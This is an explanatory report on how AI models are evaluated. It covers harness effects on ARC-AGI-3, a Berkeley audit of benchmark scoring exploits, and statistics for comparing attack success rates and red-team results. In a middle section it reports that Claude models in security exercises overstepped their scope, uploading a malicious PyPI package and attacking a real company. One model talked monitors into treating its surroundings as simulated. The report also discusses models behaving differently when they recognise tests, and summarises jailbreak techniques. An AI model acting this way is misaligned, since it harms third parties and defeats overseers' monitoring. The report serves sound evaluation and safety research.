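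ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two harnesses. The standard one is the same for every developer's models, and the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The adapted one uses the developer's own features. For OpenAI's models, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. The scores for the two newer models below come from an ARC Prize announcement that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes:

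| Model and reasoning setting | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | 98.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100.0% |

With the adapted harness, the benchmark is saturated and all five scores lie within 3.3 points of each other, but with the standard harness they span 53 points. More reasoning hardly helps with the adapted harness but helps a great deal with the standard one, although the low setting oddly did worse than no reasoning.

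The argument over which score to use began with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to The Decoder, it scored only 7.8% in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI objected that this stopped the model from learning as it played, because it trains its models to keep their reasoning, and they do so in ChatGPT. ARC Prize replied that a shared setup without developers' own settings keeps comparisons fair. It now publishes both scores and says a future artificial general intelligence should be able to manage with the minimal interface.

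Both sides have a point. In effect, the standard harness stresses the model by removing most of its working memory, which lowers GPT-6.2 Astra's score by 29.7 points. Both scores therefore reflect the harness as well as the model. Someone deciding whether to use the model in OpenAI's own products should look at the adapted score. The standard score shows how well the model performs when it has to select what to write down itself.

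The harness also affects comparisons with people. With the adapted harness, GPT-6 Astra at its maximum setting needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. That baseline is the median among players who completed the level, excluding those who gave up. In a third harness, Astra could also write and run code, and it built its own maze solver for one game. The human players had no such tools, and ARC Prize treats that result as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

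### Scores without solutions

An agent that can act in its test environment may also be able to tamper with its own scoring. In April 2026, Berkeley researchers Hao Wang, Qiuyang Mang, Alvin Cheung, Koushik Sen and Dawn Song (AI Beat, 2026) published an audit of eight well-known agent benchmarks. Their program searched for flaws in the scoring and exploited them. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), the program scored 100% on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the eighth without solving a single task.

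The team's write-up, *How We Broke Top AI Agent Benchmarks*, blames a shared design fault: nobody had built the scoring to withstand a system that pursues the score instead of the task. A summary on daily.dev lists seven recurring weaknesses, and each suggests a check:

| Weakness | Check or remedy |
|---|---|
| The agent can reach the judge's files | Score on a separate machine after the agent has stopped |
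| The answers come with the task | Store them where the agent has no access |
| The judge runs the agent's text as code | Treat everything the agent writes as plain data |
| The agent's text can steer a judging model | Try the judge on wrong answers that contain instructions to it |
| Loose text matching | Submit wrong answers that contain the right words |
| Faulty scoring rules | Submit an empty answer, which should score zero |
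| The judge trusts results that the agent's code reports | Measure the results independently |

Submitting an empty answer is the easiest of these checks, and one of the eight benchmarks would have failed it because its scoring program did not examine the answer's contents. Testers should also submit a correct solution, ideally several written in different ways, and confirm that all pass. Many of the programming tasks that OpenAI audited would have failed that check.

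The audit shows that a score alone cannot rule out cheating, though it does not show that any published score came from cheating. If an agent solves half the tasks and exploits the judge on a tenth of the others, it scores 55%, and a reader cannot tell from the score that five of those points came from exploits. A tester can look for exploits by reading the logs of successful runs as carefully as those of failures.

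An agent's reasoning can also persuade the language models that judge it. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event. They would have missed the company's most serious incident because Claude Mythos 5 had argued that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitors accepted this.

### When a test reaches the real world

That incident was one of four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during security exercises. In each case, the testers had told the model it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. All four exercises came from the same outside partner, and Anthropic had switched off the usual cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests.

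Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed attacking it was within the scope of the exercise.

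AISI had a similar failure with a connection it had deliberately opened to give agents the tools a real attacker would have. It ran one challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing*. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes its tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during each run and a review of test design.

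Besides doing harm, a leak spoils the measurement. An agent that attacks a real company is no longer working on the exercise, so its success or failure there is little evidence of how it would handle the difficulty the tester planned. Sealing the environment avoids this but also cuts off search engines, software downloads and outside services. An agent that fails in a sealed network might succeed with access to them, so the score may underestimate what a real attacker could do.

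The leaks, however, produced evidence of behaviour that the planned tests had missed. Anthropic says its pre-release checks gave no warning of misconduct this severe. It had never run a security exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

### When the model recognises the test

If a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, the measured rate of bad behaviour depends on how often it believes this. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs it takes for tests and 10% of the runs it takes for real work. If it recognises half of the tests, the tester measures a rate of 5.5%. If a later version recognises 90% of them, the measured rate falls to 1.9%, even though that version still misbehaves in 10% of the runs it takes for real work.

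This makes recent results hard to interpret. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but showed more signs of knowing it was being tested. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that equal scores with more test awareness mean developers are losing ground. He may be right, but that depends on how much the newer model's behaviour changes when it notices a test, which the scores don't measure.

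Models that recognize a simulation can also raise the measured rate of harmful actions. In Anthropic's replications, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. Some of those runs might have ended harmlessly on a real network, so the 30% rate may be too high as a forecast, and Anthropic is cautious about applying it outside the simulation.

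Counting how often a model mentions a test is an unreliable way to measure how often it recognizes one. A model may recognize a test without writing that down, or it may claim to be in a simulation because the claim excuses its next action. Anthropic found signs of the second problem in Mythos 5. When it showed fresh copies of the model individual outputs from the incident, without the rest of the log, the copies were much more likely than the original to take those outputs as signs of a real system.

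A better method is to vary how real the environment appears during the test. Anthropic restarted its models from points in the incident logs, edited the evidence they saw and checked whether their actions changed. Mythos 5 kept going as the signs of a real network became clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack. A third model, an internal research system, had stopped on its own during its incident when it realised that the network was real, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

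## When results from different models can be compared

Many of the tests described so far give each model its own items, opponent or harness. That works for studying one model, but readers soon compare the results to choose a product or to claim that one attack beats another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025) explain when comparisons of attack success rates are justified. Most of their argument applies to other scores too.

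### Two conditions

As a medical analogy, suppose 65% of patients survive for two years on a new treatment and 40% survive for three years on the standard one. Nobody can conclude from this that the new treatment is better. A larger trial wouldn't help, because the two rates cover different periods.

An attack success rate estimates an exact quantity in the world, called its estimand. According to Chouldechova and colleagues, rates can be compared only if their estimands are comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its estimand. Margins of error don't show whether either condition is met, because they account only for random variation.

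To define the estimand, a tester writes down a threat model with three parts:

- The success criterion says which responses count as a failure by the target, as an ideal expert would decide.
- The distribution of goals says which harmful requests the test stands for, and in what proportions.
- The conditions say what the attacker knows, what they may do and what resources they have.

The tester also has to say how they combine the results of individual attempts into one result for each goal. The term "attack success rate" makes this step easy to miss, because it usually means the share of goals reached, not the share of attacks that worked.

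In practice, testers use a judge in place of the ideal expert and a list of prompts in place of the distribution of goals. A comparison can therefore fail because two testers had different threat models, or because their judges or prompts poorly represented what the threat models describe.

### One attempt against 392

The number of attempts is the easiest test condition to overlook. The formula for repeated runs of an agent also applies to attacks. If each attempt has a chance *p* of succeeding, at least one of *K* independent attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*. A 1% chance per attempt becomes 10% over 10 attempts, 39% over 50 and 98% over 392.

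The figure of 392 comes from a 2023 comparison by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues. They reported that their attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Llama 2 13B Chat, an open-weight model, while an established attack called GCG succeeded on 31%. GCG searches for a string of characters that makes the model comply when added to a request. The team ran GCG for 500 steps on each request and then took a single response. Their own method left the request unchanged and varied the settings that control how the model picks its words. They drew eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings and used a scoring model to select the most promising of the 392.

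If all requests were equally easy, a success chance of less than 0.6% per attempt would be enough to reach an 89% success rate with 392 attempts at each request, so we can't tell from the two rates which attack is more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest a fairer comparison that counts GCG as successful if any of 392 strings from its search works.

In one experiment, the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat responded to 100 requests, 49 times each, under every setting. A single response's average chance of success stayed near 20% under almost every setting. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 responses rose with the temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random as it increases.

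Both can be true because extra attempts help only with requests that succeed some of the time. A higher temperature gave a small chance of success to many requests that had none and lowered the chance for others, so the average barely changed.

Repeating a plain request is therefore a strong attack. In a 2024 comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Junjie Chu and colleagues, the best method succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama 2 7B Chat with about 50 attempts each, and most of the others stayed below 60%. Sending the same requests once without a jailbreak, the study's baseline, succeeded on 31%. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent the plain requests 50 times each at a high temperature, the success rate was 83%. They used a different judge, so the gap between 83% and 88% is weak evidence that the best jailbreak works better, but it is doubtful that most of the 17 methods work better than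 repeating the plain request.

### Errors in the prompts and the judge

Two tests can have the same threat model and still fail the second condition. The 160 requests in the study by Chu and colleagues were supposed to break AI companies' rules, but one of them asked for tips on using adult dating apps. The study also reported success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for requests about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues read the ten requests in that category and found one clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two harmless questions, so answering most of them doesn't show that a model is unsafe.

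A judge's errors distort the rate in a way that is easy to calculate. Let *a* be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge catches, and FPR the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Then:

expected rate = TPR × *a* + FPR × (1 − *a*)

Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two equally vulnerable systems and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. The error rates in the table are the ones that produce their figures:

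| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Real successes caught (TPR) | 76% | 90% |
| Failed attacks wrongly counted (FPR) | 16% | 30% |
| Accuracy of the judge | 80% | 80% |
| Expected reported rate | 46% | 60% |

The 14-point gap comes entirely from the judge. The judge also affected the results in one published test of real models. A rule-based judge gave Claude Haiku a success rate of 24% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 40%. A ChatGPT judge reversed the order, giving Haiku 64% and Sonnet 36%.

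A tester who knows both of the judge's error rates for each system can calculate the true rate: *a* = (reported rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR). This gives 50% for both systems in the table. The correction makes the margin of error about two thirds larger and requires enough human labels to estimate the judge's errors on each system separately.

A judge's error rates on one set of responses may not hold for another. When Maple and colleagues checked the judge in MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark against human labels, it missed 16.4% of unsafe responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. At those error rates, it would have called at least 37.9% of the benchmark's responses unsafe, yet the overall rate under attack was only 18.65%. The judge must have flagged a much smaller share of safe responses in the benchmark, perhaps because the labelled responses were harder to judge. Maple and colleagues expect their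 grading against a reference system to remove part of the error that all systems share. They acknowledge that errors may also differ between systems, and grading cannot remove those differences.

False alarms distort results most when a test allows many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe responses and one flag counts as a success, a system that never fails will appear to fail on 98% of goals after 392 attempts. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem in practice, using 6,642 human-labelled responses from four open-weight models under five kinds of attack. In one comparison, Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 random variations of each request, had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after the team allowed for false alarms. The paper recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request instead of stopping at the first.

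The paper also concludes that judges do little better than chance, which is too pessimistic as a general claim. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, so the sample left out most of the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The more useful finding for comparing models is that a judge's accuracy depends on whose responses it is judging. On plain requests, the same judge was right about 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for a larger Gemma model. Using several judges together did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

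More data doesn't remove the error caused by a judge's biases. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) corrected for a judge's preference for longer answers and answers in a particular position, using a set of chat comparisons. Even with all the data, the corrected and uncorrected rankings had a Kendall's tau of 0.80, so they ordered about one in ten pairs of models differently.

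Ordinary benchmarks have the same weakness, although their judge may be a short program that looks for the letter of the chosen answer. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that used a placeholder character to show models the required answer format. One large model copied the placeholder's style of lettering, scored 58.2% and came last. With the character changed, it scored 83.9% and came first. The original prompt made another model lose credit on only 17 of 60,389 questions, so the error fell almost entirely on one model.

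### When testers disagree about harm

Two judges can also disagree without either making a mistake, because they define success differently. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others borrowed a definition from earlier work or relied on whatever the judging model had learned.

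The team then gave eight common judges the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama 2 7B and half from Llama 3 8B, all under the GCG attack. A human annotator counted 4.2% of the attacks on Llama 2 and 5.0% of those on Llama 3 as successes, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Two judges gave opposite rankings:

| Judge | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotator | 4.2% | 5.0% |
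| HarmBench classifier | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 3.5% | 7.7% |

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successes that the annotator found on Llama 3, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation, such as fake news. OpenAI Moderation flagged 34 Llama 3 responses that the annotator did not count. Nearly all of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons, and flagging a refusal as harmful is plainly an error. Whether a joke article written in reply to a request for fake news counts as a success depends on the definition, because it follows the instruction but is unlikely to harm anyone.

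Wan and colleagues had only one annotator for these responses, and only the gap found by OpenAI Moderation was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Under the other six judges, the two models were within a point of each other. Under all eight, a second attack, which disables the model's refusals from the inside, had a success rate 58 to 91 percentage points higher than GCG's. Large differences can therefore show up even with a poor choice of judge, but such a choice often changes the ranking of models with similar rates.

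Success rates also depend on the scoring threshold. One judge rated harm from 1 to 5. Counting scores of 3 or more as successes gave a rate of 4.6%, while counting only scores of 5 gave 1.3%. If a paper doesn't report its threshold, readers can't tell what its success rate measures.

### Tests built with one of the models

A test can be unfair because of how its makers chose the questions, even with a perfect judge and equal budgets. Suppose two models each fail 20% of a large set of questions, and their mistakes are unrelated. A tester who wants a harder test keeps only the questions that the first model failed. The first model now scores 0% and the second still scores 80%, although they are equally good. A third model that shares most of the first one's mistakes will also do badly.

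*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect of adversarial filtering on 18 language models, using four sets of questions. The filter trained many simple classifiers on one model's internal representations of the questions, then discarded the questions that these classifiers usually got right. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MultiNLI test. After filtering with the strongest model, no model scored above 45%, compared with 33% for guessing.

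The models' ranking often changed depending on which model had filtered the test. Some of this was noise, because the scores were so close after filtering that a few questions could change the order. But there was also a consistent bias against models built on the same base as the filtering model, which usually fell several places and never rose. Filtering also tended to keep questions on which human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison came to depend on the most doubtful answers.

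Those models are now old, but newer tests show a similar pattern. In *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, Ovcharov (2026) filtered 11,990 multiple-choice items from Ukraine's examination for judges to remove those a model could answer from the options alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 saw each item's four options in eight random orders without the question, and Ovcharov discarded the items it got right at least five times. On the remaining 8,128 items, Haiku scored 20.4% from the options alone, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%.

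The filter removed Haiku's lucky guesses but left many of GPT-5.6's. Models whose guesses resembled Haiku's tended to lose more from the filtering, although the relationship is only moderate without one model that nearly always answered "A". Comparing how models score when they answer without seeing the question would therefore be unfair to Haiku.

When the question was shown, the results gave little sign that the filter was unfair to Haiku. Haiku scored 23 percentage points lower on a sample of the kept items than on a sample of the discarded ones, but this was not unusual, since the difference for the other twelve models ranged from almost nothing to 28 points. A filter seems to penalise the model it uses mainly on the behaviour it selects for.

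Filtering with several models can reduce the bias. For a test of everyday knowledge about Taiwan, Huang and colleagues kept 1,696 of 2,665 questions, dropping only those that all seven models had answered correctly. They checked for bias by repeating the selection without one model and testing that model on the result. Of the six models they report, only two swapped places, and their scores had originally differed by less than a point.

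Belonging to the pool may still have lowered a model's score slightly. Gemma 4 31B, which was in the pool, led Qwen3.8-27B, which was not, by 1.9 points on the full set of questions, but the two tied at 59.0% on the filtered set. When the team selected questions without using Gemma 4, that model scored 61.3%. A difference of about two points is within the margin of error and far smaller than the gap between Haiku and GPT-5.6.

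Filtering a benchmark's questions can leave the ranking of models largely unchanged, at least when their scores are far enough apart. *MMGist* (2026) cut 23,250 questions about images to 7,262 by removing those that were too easy or hardly required the image. Average scores fell by 20.3 points, but 21 of 27 models moved by at most one place in the ranking.

Models that write test items, rather than just filter them, can gain an advantage. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (2025) found that three leading models did better than they should have on tests they had generated, and that more varied items reduced the effect. In *SemVerBench* (2026), a test about software version rules, no model had a statistically significant advantage on items from its own family. But there were only 60 items per family, so even GPT-4.1's 10-point lead could have been chance.

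The effect can reverse when models are used to write attacks. *JMedEthicBench* (2026) used several models to write conversations that push a medical chatbot towards unethical advice. After adjustment for the quality of each model and the difficulty of each conversation, Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on a ten-point safety scale when a Claude model had written the conversation. Gemini and Qwen models showed no clear difference. The adjustment may exaggerate the result for Claude, because models that score near the top have little room to do better on easy conversations.

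To prevent this bias, MLCommons prohibits testing a model that helped to create or tune the attacks. Despite this rule, the first full release included Qwen2.5-7B, which had helped to write the prompts for one attack and was one of three models on which the team compared attack settings. Maple and colleagues calculate that removing the affected attack would not change the model's grade. Their calculation doesn't cover the comparison of settings, which could have biased the other attacks against Qwen too.

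For the next version, MLCommons plans to check every candidate against a list of the models used to build the test. The check will look for the same checkpoint, or trained version of a model, so related models will still be eligible. The other two models used to compare attack settings were Gemma 2 9B and DeepSeek-R1, and the systems tested included their newer relatives Gemma 4 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The results of Phang and colleagues suggest that relatives should be checked too, although these two gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it, so any penalty was too small to show.

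### Ways to make results comparable

Testers have five main remedies, and each gives up something that made the stress test useful:

| Remedy | What it restores | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Equal test budgets | The same number of chances for every attack or target | Knowledge of what happens beyond the budget |
| A shared pool of attacks from several models | The same items for every target, without singling out one of them | Attacks tailored to each target |
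| Replay of frozen attacks | Exact repetition, for example before and after a fix | New attacks, and fairness to the model on which the tester found the old ones |
| Anchor items | One scale for models that received different items | The freedom to replace those items when they leak |
| A fixed core beside an adaptive part | A fair ranking from the core and a search for failures from the rest | A single total, and the money for a second test |

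A comparison needs at least equal attempt budgets, but the ranking can still change with the size of the budget. Suppose that attacks on one system always succeed for 20% of requests and never for the others, while every request to a second system has a 2% chance of success per attempt. After one attempt, the success rates are 20% and 2%. They are about equal after 11 attempts, and after 50 they are 20% and 64%. A tester who allows five attempts will recommend a different system from one who allows fifty, even though both measured correctly. This is another reason to report the rate after every attempt, so that readers can use the budget that matches their own risk.

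The same number of attempts may also involve very different amounts of work. GCG ran 500 steps of computation on each request before its one attempt, while repeating a question requires only one more reply. Whether to equalise attempts, computing or money depends on what limits the attacker in the threat model.

Testing models on a shared pool of attacks is fair to the models on which the attacks were found, but it makes other models look safer by comparison. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks, 67% worked again on the model they were found on and 12% worked on others. At those rates, a pool drawn equally from three models would succeed about 30% of the time against each of the three, but only 12% of the time against an equally vulnerable fourth. The tester can correct for this by scoring each model only on attacks found on other models. This excludes the attacks most likely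 to succeed against each model, so the resulting rates are suitable for ranking models but too low to estimate risk.

Frozen attacks have a narrower use. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) describes a fixed set of questions that a program had developed adaptively. The ranking of models hardly changed under stricter or looser rules for keeping questions, but this doesn't test whether the set is unfair to the models used to develop it.

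Models can sometimes be placed on a common scale without a special set of anchor items. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rates models and items together, much like chess players, and counts a correct answer as a model's win against the item. Models can then answer different subsets of the items, as long as the subsets overlap. As with the Rasch scale, the order of difficulty has to be the same for every model. An attack that adapts to its target cannot serve as an anchor, because no two models face the same version of it.

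A fixed core beside an adaptive part is the best choice for most testers who can afford both, because they can use the core to compare models and the adaptive part to look for each model's particular weaknesses. The core can be an ordinary paired test with a fixed list of attacks, a stated budget and the same harness for every model. Testers can then treat models differently in the adaptive part. This works only if they report the two results separately, because a combined score would make the ranking partly reflect the unequal treatment.

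The remedies in the table don't correct for a judge that makes different errors on different models. To correct for this, the tester needs people to label a sample of responses from every system, including some that the judge passed as safe. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack.

### Tests that only look for failures

Some testers will say they don't want to compare models, only to find faults for a developer to fix, and that equal budgets or frozen items would slow them down. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this, calling such work a kind of existence proof and saying that their argument is not aimed at it. If a coding assistant reveals a password, the developer has a problem, however many attempts it took and whatever other assistants do. The tester needs to confirm only that the password was real and that the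 developer cares about that kind of attack.

The exemption no longer applies once someone counts failures. A claim that the new version has fewer failures than the old one, or that a fix halved the attack success rate, is a comparison. If the second search was shorter, or the attacker had run out of ideas, the number of failures could fall without any improvement in the system. Deciding which of two faults to fix first may also depend on which one attackers reach more often, and a search that spent most of its budget on one fault cannot measure that.

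Testers who only want to find failures can search however they like if they publish the failures without a failure rate. To show that a fix worked, they can rerun the original attacks on the model before and after the fix, with the same number of attempts and the same judge, and then run a new search with the same budget on each version. The rerun shows whether the fix stops the known attacks, and the new search tests whether small changes to those attacks get around it.

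## What a pass or a failure proves

If the new search finds nothing, how strongly that suggests the model is safe depends on how likely an unsafe model would be to get the same result.

### What zero failures are worth

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turns this into a calculation by comparing two hypothetical models. An unsafe model fails a share *p*₁ of trials, and an acceptable one fails a smaller share *p*₀. The unsafe model passes one trial with probability 1 − *p*₁, so it passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability (1 − *p*₁)^*n*. For the acceptable model, the probability is (1 − *p*₀)^*n*. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of a clean result:

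likelihood ratio = [(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]^*n*

After a clean result, the odds that the model is unsafe shrink by this factor. Each halving of the odds counts as one bit of evidence. The table applies the formula to 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests:

| Failure rates (unsafe, acceptable) | Chance that the unsafe model passes all 520 | Chance that the acceptable model passes all 520 | Evidence from a clean result | Clean trials needed to cut the odds tenfold |
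|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 0.5% | 0.5% | 7.4% | 3.8 bits | 458 |
| 0.1%, 0.05% | 59% | 77% | 0.4 bits | 4,602 |
| 0.01%, 0.005% | 94.9% | 97.4% | 0.04 bits | 46,049 |

Someone who starts at even odds and sees no failures in the test would end up 93% confident that the model is acceptable if unacceptable models fail 1% of the time and acceptable ones 0.5%. If those rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, they would be only 56% confident. A pass is weaker evidence when failures are rarer, because even an unacceptable model would probably have passed.

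How much evidence is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as needlessly delaying an acceptable one. If the regulator starts from even odds, the odds that the model is unsafe must fall a hundredfold before release. That takes 915 trials without a failure if an unsafe model fails 1% of the time, 9,204 if it fails 0.1% of the time and 92,097 if it fails 0.01% of the time. Kaur treats 100,000 trials as a practical ceiling and concludes that, for much rarer failures, developers need another kind of evidence rather than a bigger benchmark.

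Clean results that give strong evidence are also hard to get. A model with a failure rate of 0.5% should fail two or three of 520 prompts, so it usually won't have a clean record. When the unsafe rate is double the acceptable one, each failure cancels about one bit of evidence for the acceptable hypothesis. With rates of 1% and 0.5%, a model can fail up to three of the 520 prompts and the result still favours the acceptable hypothesis. With rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a single failure makes the result favour the unsafe one. Kaur writes that at the higher rates a clean result outweighs a single failure, by 3.8 bits to 2.8, but both results favour the acceptable hypothesis.

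A laboratory can also report a clean result as an upper limit on the failure rate, without comparing two hypotheses. After *n* trials with no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 520 trials, the exact limit is 0.57%, or one in 174. Kaur points out that laboratories already have the data to publish such limits.

### What counts as a trial

These calculations assume that the trials are independent, but prompts built from the same template tend to pass or fail together. The standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts count as about 153 independent ones, and the 3.8 bits fall to roughly 1.1.

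Sampling several answers to each prompt causes a similar problem. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had drawn a response worse than a standard refusal, but the company had sampled five responses per prompt, so readers cannot calculate the share of responses that were bad. That share matters more to users than the share of prompts that drew a bad response.

Kaur counts a whole adaptive attack campaign as one trial, even if it contains 100 messages, because the messages depend on one another. A second trial requires a new attacker, or at least one with no memory of the first campaign.

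A clean result also applies only to the kind of prompt in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This is unsurprising, since the benchmarks' designers wanted to imitate attackers, not ordinary users. A comparison with real attacks would be more useful, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

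### Tests that break every model

The formula also works for attacks, where the two rates are the chance that a campaign breaks an unsafe model and the chance that it breaks an acceptable one. If these are 90% and 10%, a single failed campaign has a likelihood ratio of 0.1/0.9, or one ninth, which is 3.2 bits of evidence that the model is acceptable. A fixed benchmark with failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 clean prompts to provide the same amount of evidence.

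If the campaign breaks both kinds of model 90% of the time, the ratio is 1. Neither a failed attack nor a successful one is then evidence about whether the model is safe, because each result is equally likely for either kind. With rates of 90% and 85%, five failed campaigns together provide 2.9 bits of evidence, less than one failed campaign provides with rates of 90% and 10%. Kaur chose these figures as illustrations and did not measure them.

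An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts the test allowed. Enough repeated attempts will get past almost any model's safeguards, so a test that allows many attempts can have a success rate near 100% and still not separate dangerous models from tolerable ones.

To measure how well a test distinguishes dangerous models from acceptable ones, the tester has to run it on a known example of each. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build models with the dangerous behaviour but hardly ever report how often their tests detect it. A known acceptable model is harder to find, because nobody can be sure that a model is acceptable. Even with both, the tester will overestimate how much a pass proves if the model being evaluated recognises tests and the dangerous reference model does not.

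### What one failure is worth

A genuine, reproducible failure shows that the model can fail in this way, but no number of trials without that failure can show that it can't.

One failure is weak evidence of how often the model fails. A single failure in 520 random trials is consistent with any failure rate from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90, at 95% confidence. If the tester found the failure by searching for it, that range doesn't apply, because the search favoured prompts likely to cause failures.

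### The worst of many subgroups

Searching results for weaknesses can also make a weakness look worse than it is. Suppose a model fails 20% of tasks of every kind, and a tester sorts 1,000 results into 20 groups of 50. The groups' failure rates will differ by chance, and the worst will be about 31% on average. On new tasks of the same kind as those in the worst group, the failure rate would be about 20%.

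Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, measure how large a gap in error rates chance alone can produce. They compare the model's error rates on questions with and without various yes-or-no properties, such as being long. They then shuffle the yes-or-no labels among the questions, which breaks any real link with the errors, and calculate the gaps again. They test a real property further only if the shuffled ones, called decoys, rarely produce as large a gap. The property must then show a gap of at least 10 percentage points, in the same direction, on questions set aside at the start.

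In one analysis, of Claude Haiku 4.5 on a benchmark of questions about long documents, only one of 34 properties passed the decoy stage, and its gap shrank from 36 points to 5 on the questions set aside. The method did find a large weakness that the team had built into another test, where the model had to look up codes in linked tables. The model's error rate was 65% when finding a project's code took three lookups and 7.5% when it took one.

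Failing to confirm a pattern is weak evidence that none exists. In simulations with samples of this size, the method confirmed a real 15-point gap less than 10% of the time. Decoys also did not improve on a standard statistical correction for testing many properties at once. In the setup with the most properties, the decoy method raised a false alarm in 8.5% of simulations with no real pattern, compared with 1.4% for the standard correction. The set of fresh questions is probably the more useful part of the method, since it reduced false alarms for both decoys and the standard correction.

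### Discovery and confirmation

The same separation can protect tests of AI agents. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Selection-Aware Stress Testing for Interactive Agents*, compare workflows, which are different ways of organising an agent's steps. They ask whether the workflow that wins on average keeps its lead when certain kinds of task become more common. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Before looking at results, fix the workflows, the claims to test and the task features that may define a weak spot. Only features known before the agent starts are allowed, such as the length of the goal or the tools it requires.
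2. Divide the tasks into a discovery half and a confirmation half, keeping all runs of the same task together.
3. On the discovery half, search for a rule that gives some tasks more weight and thereby weakens the winner's lead the most. Reject rules that depend on too few tasks.
4. Repeat the search on resampled versions of the discovery half to see whether it keeps finding a similar rule.
5. Freeze the rule and use it to compare the same workflows on the confirmation half.

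The answer to each claim is "confirmed", "not confirmed" or one of three kinds of "no claim". These three apply when the search finds no permissible rule, when the confirmation half contains too few relevant tasks, and when the rule is too unstable to trust.

Xu and colleagues tried this on 80 tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They ran three workflows twice on each task, for 480 episodes. With the model Qwen3-8B, a workflow that added planning and a checking step beat the plain one on the discovery half by three successes in 80 runs, or 3.75 percentage points. On the confirmation half, the two workflows tied. Of the ten planned claims, two were not confirmed and eight ended in "no claim" because the rules were unstable. The researchers confirmed no claims with a second model either.

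They also planted a weakness in simulated results to test whether the procedure could find it. With 200 task groups, each made up of one task and all its runs, the search picked the right rule in 92.1% of trials. The confirmation stage upheld 70.1% of these, so the full procedure detected the weakness in 64.6% of trials. When there was no weakness, it raised a false alarm less than 2% of the time.

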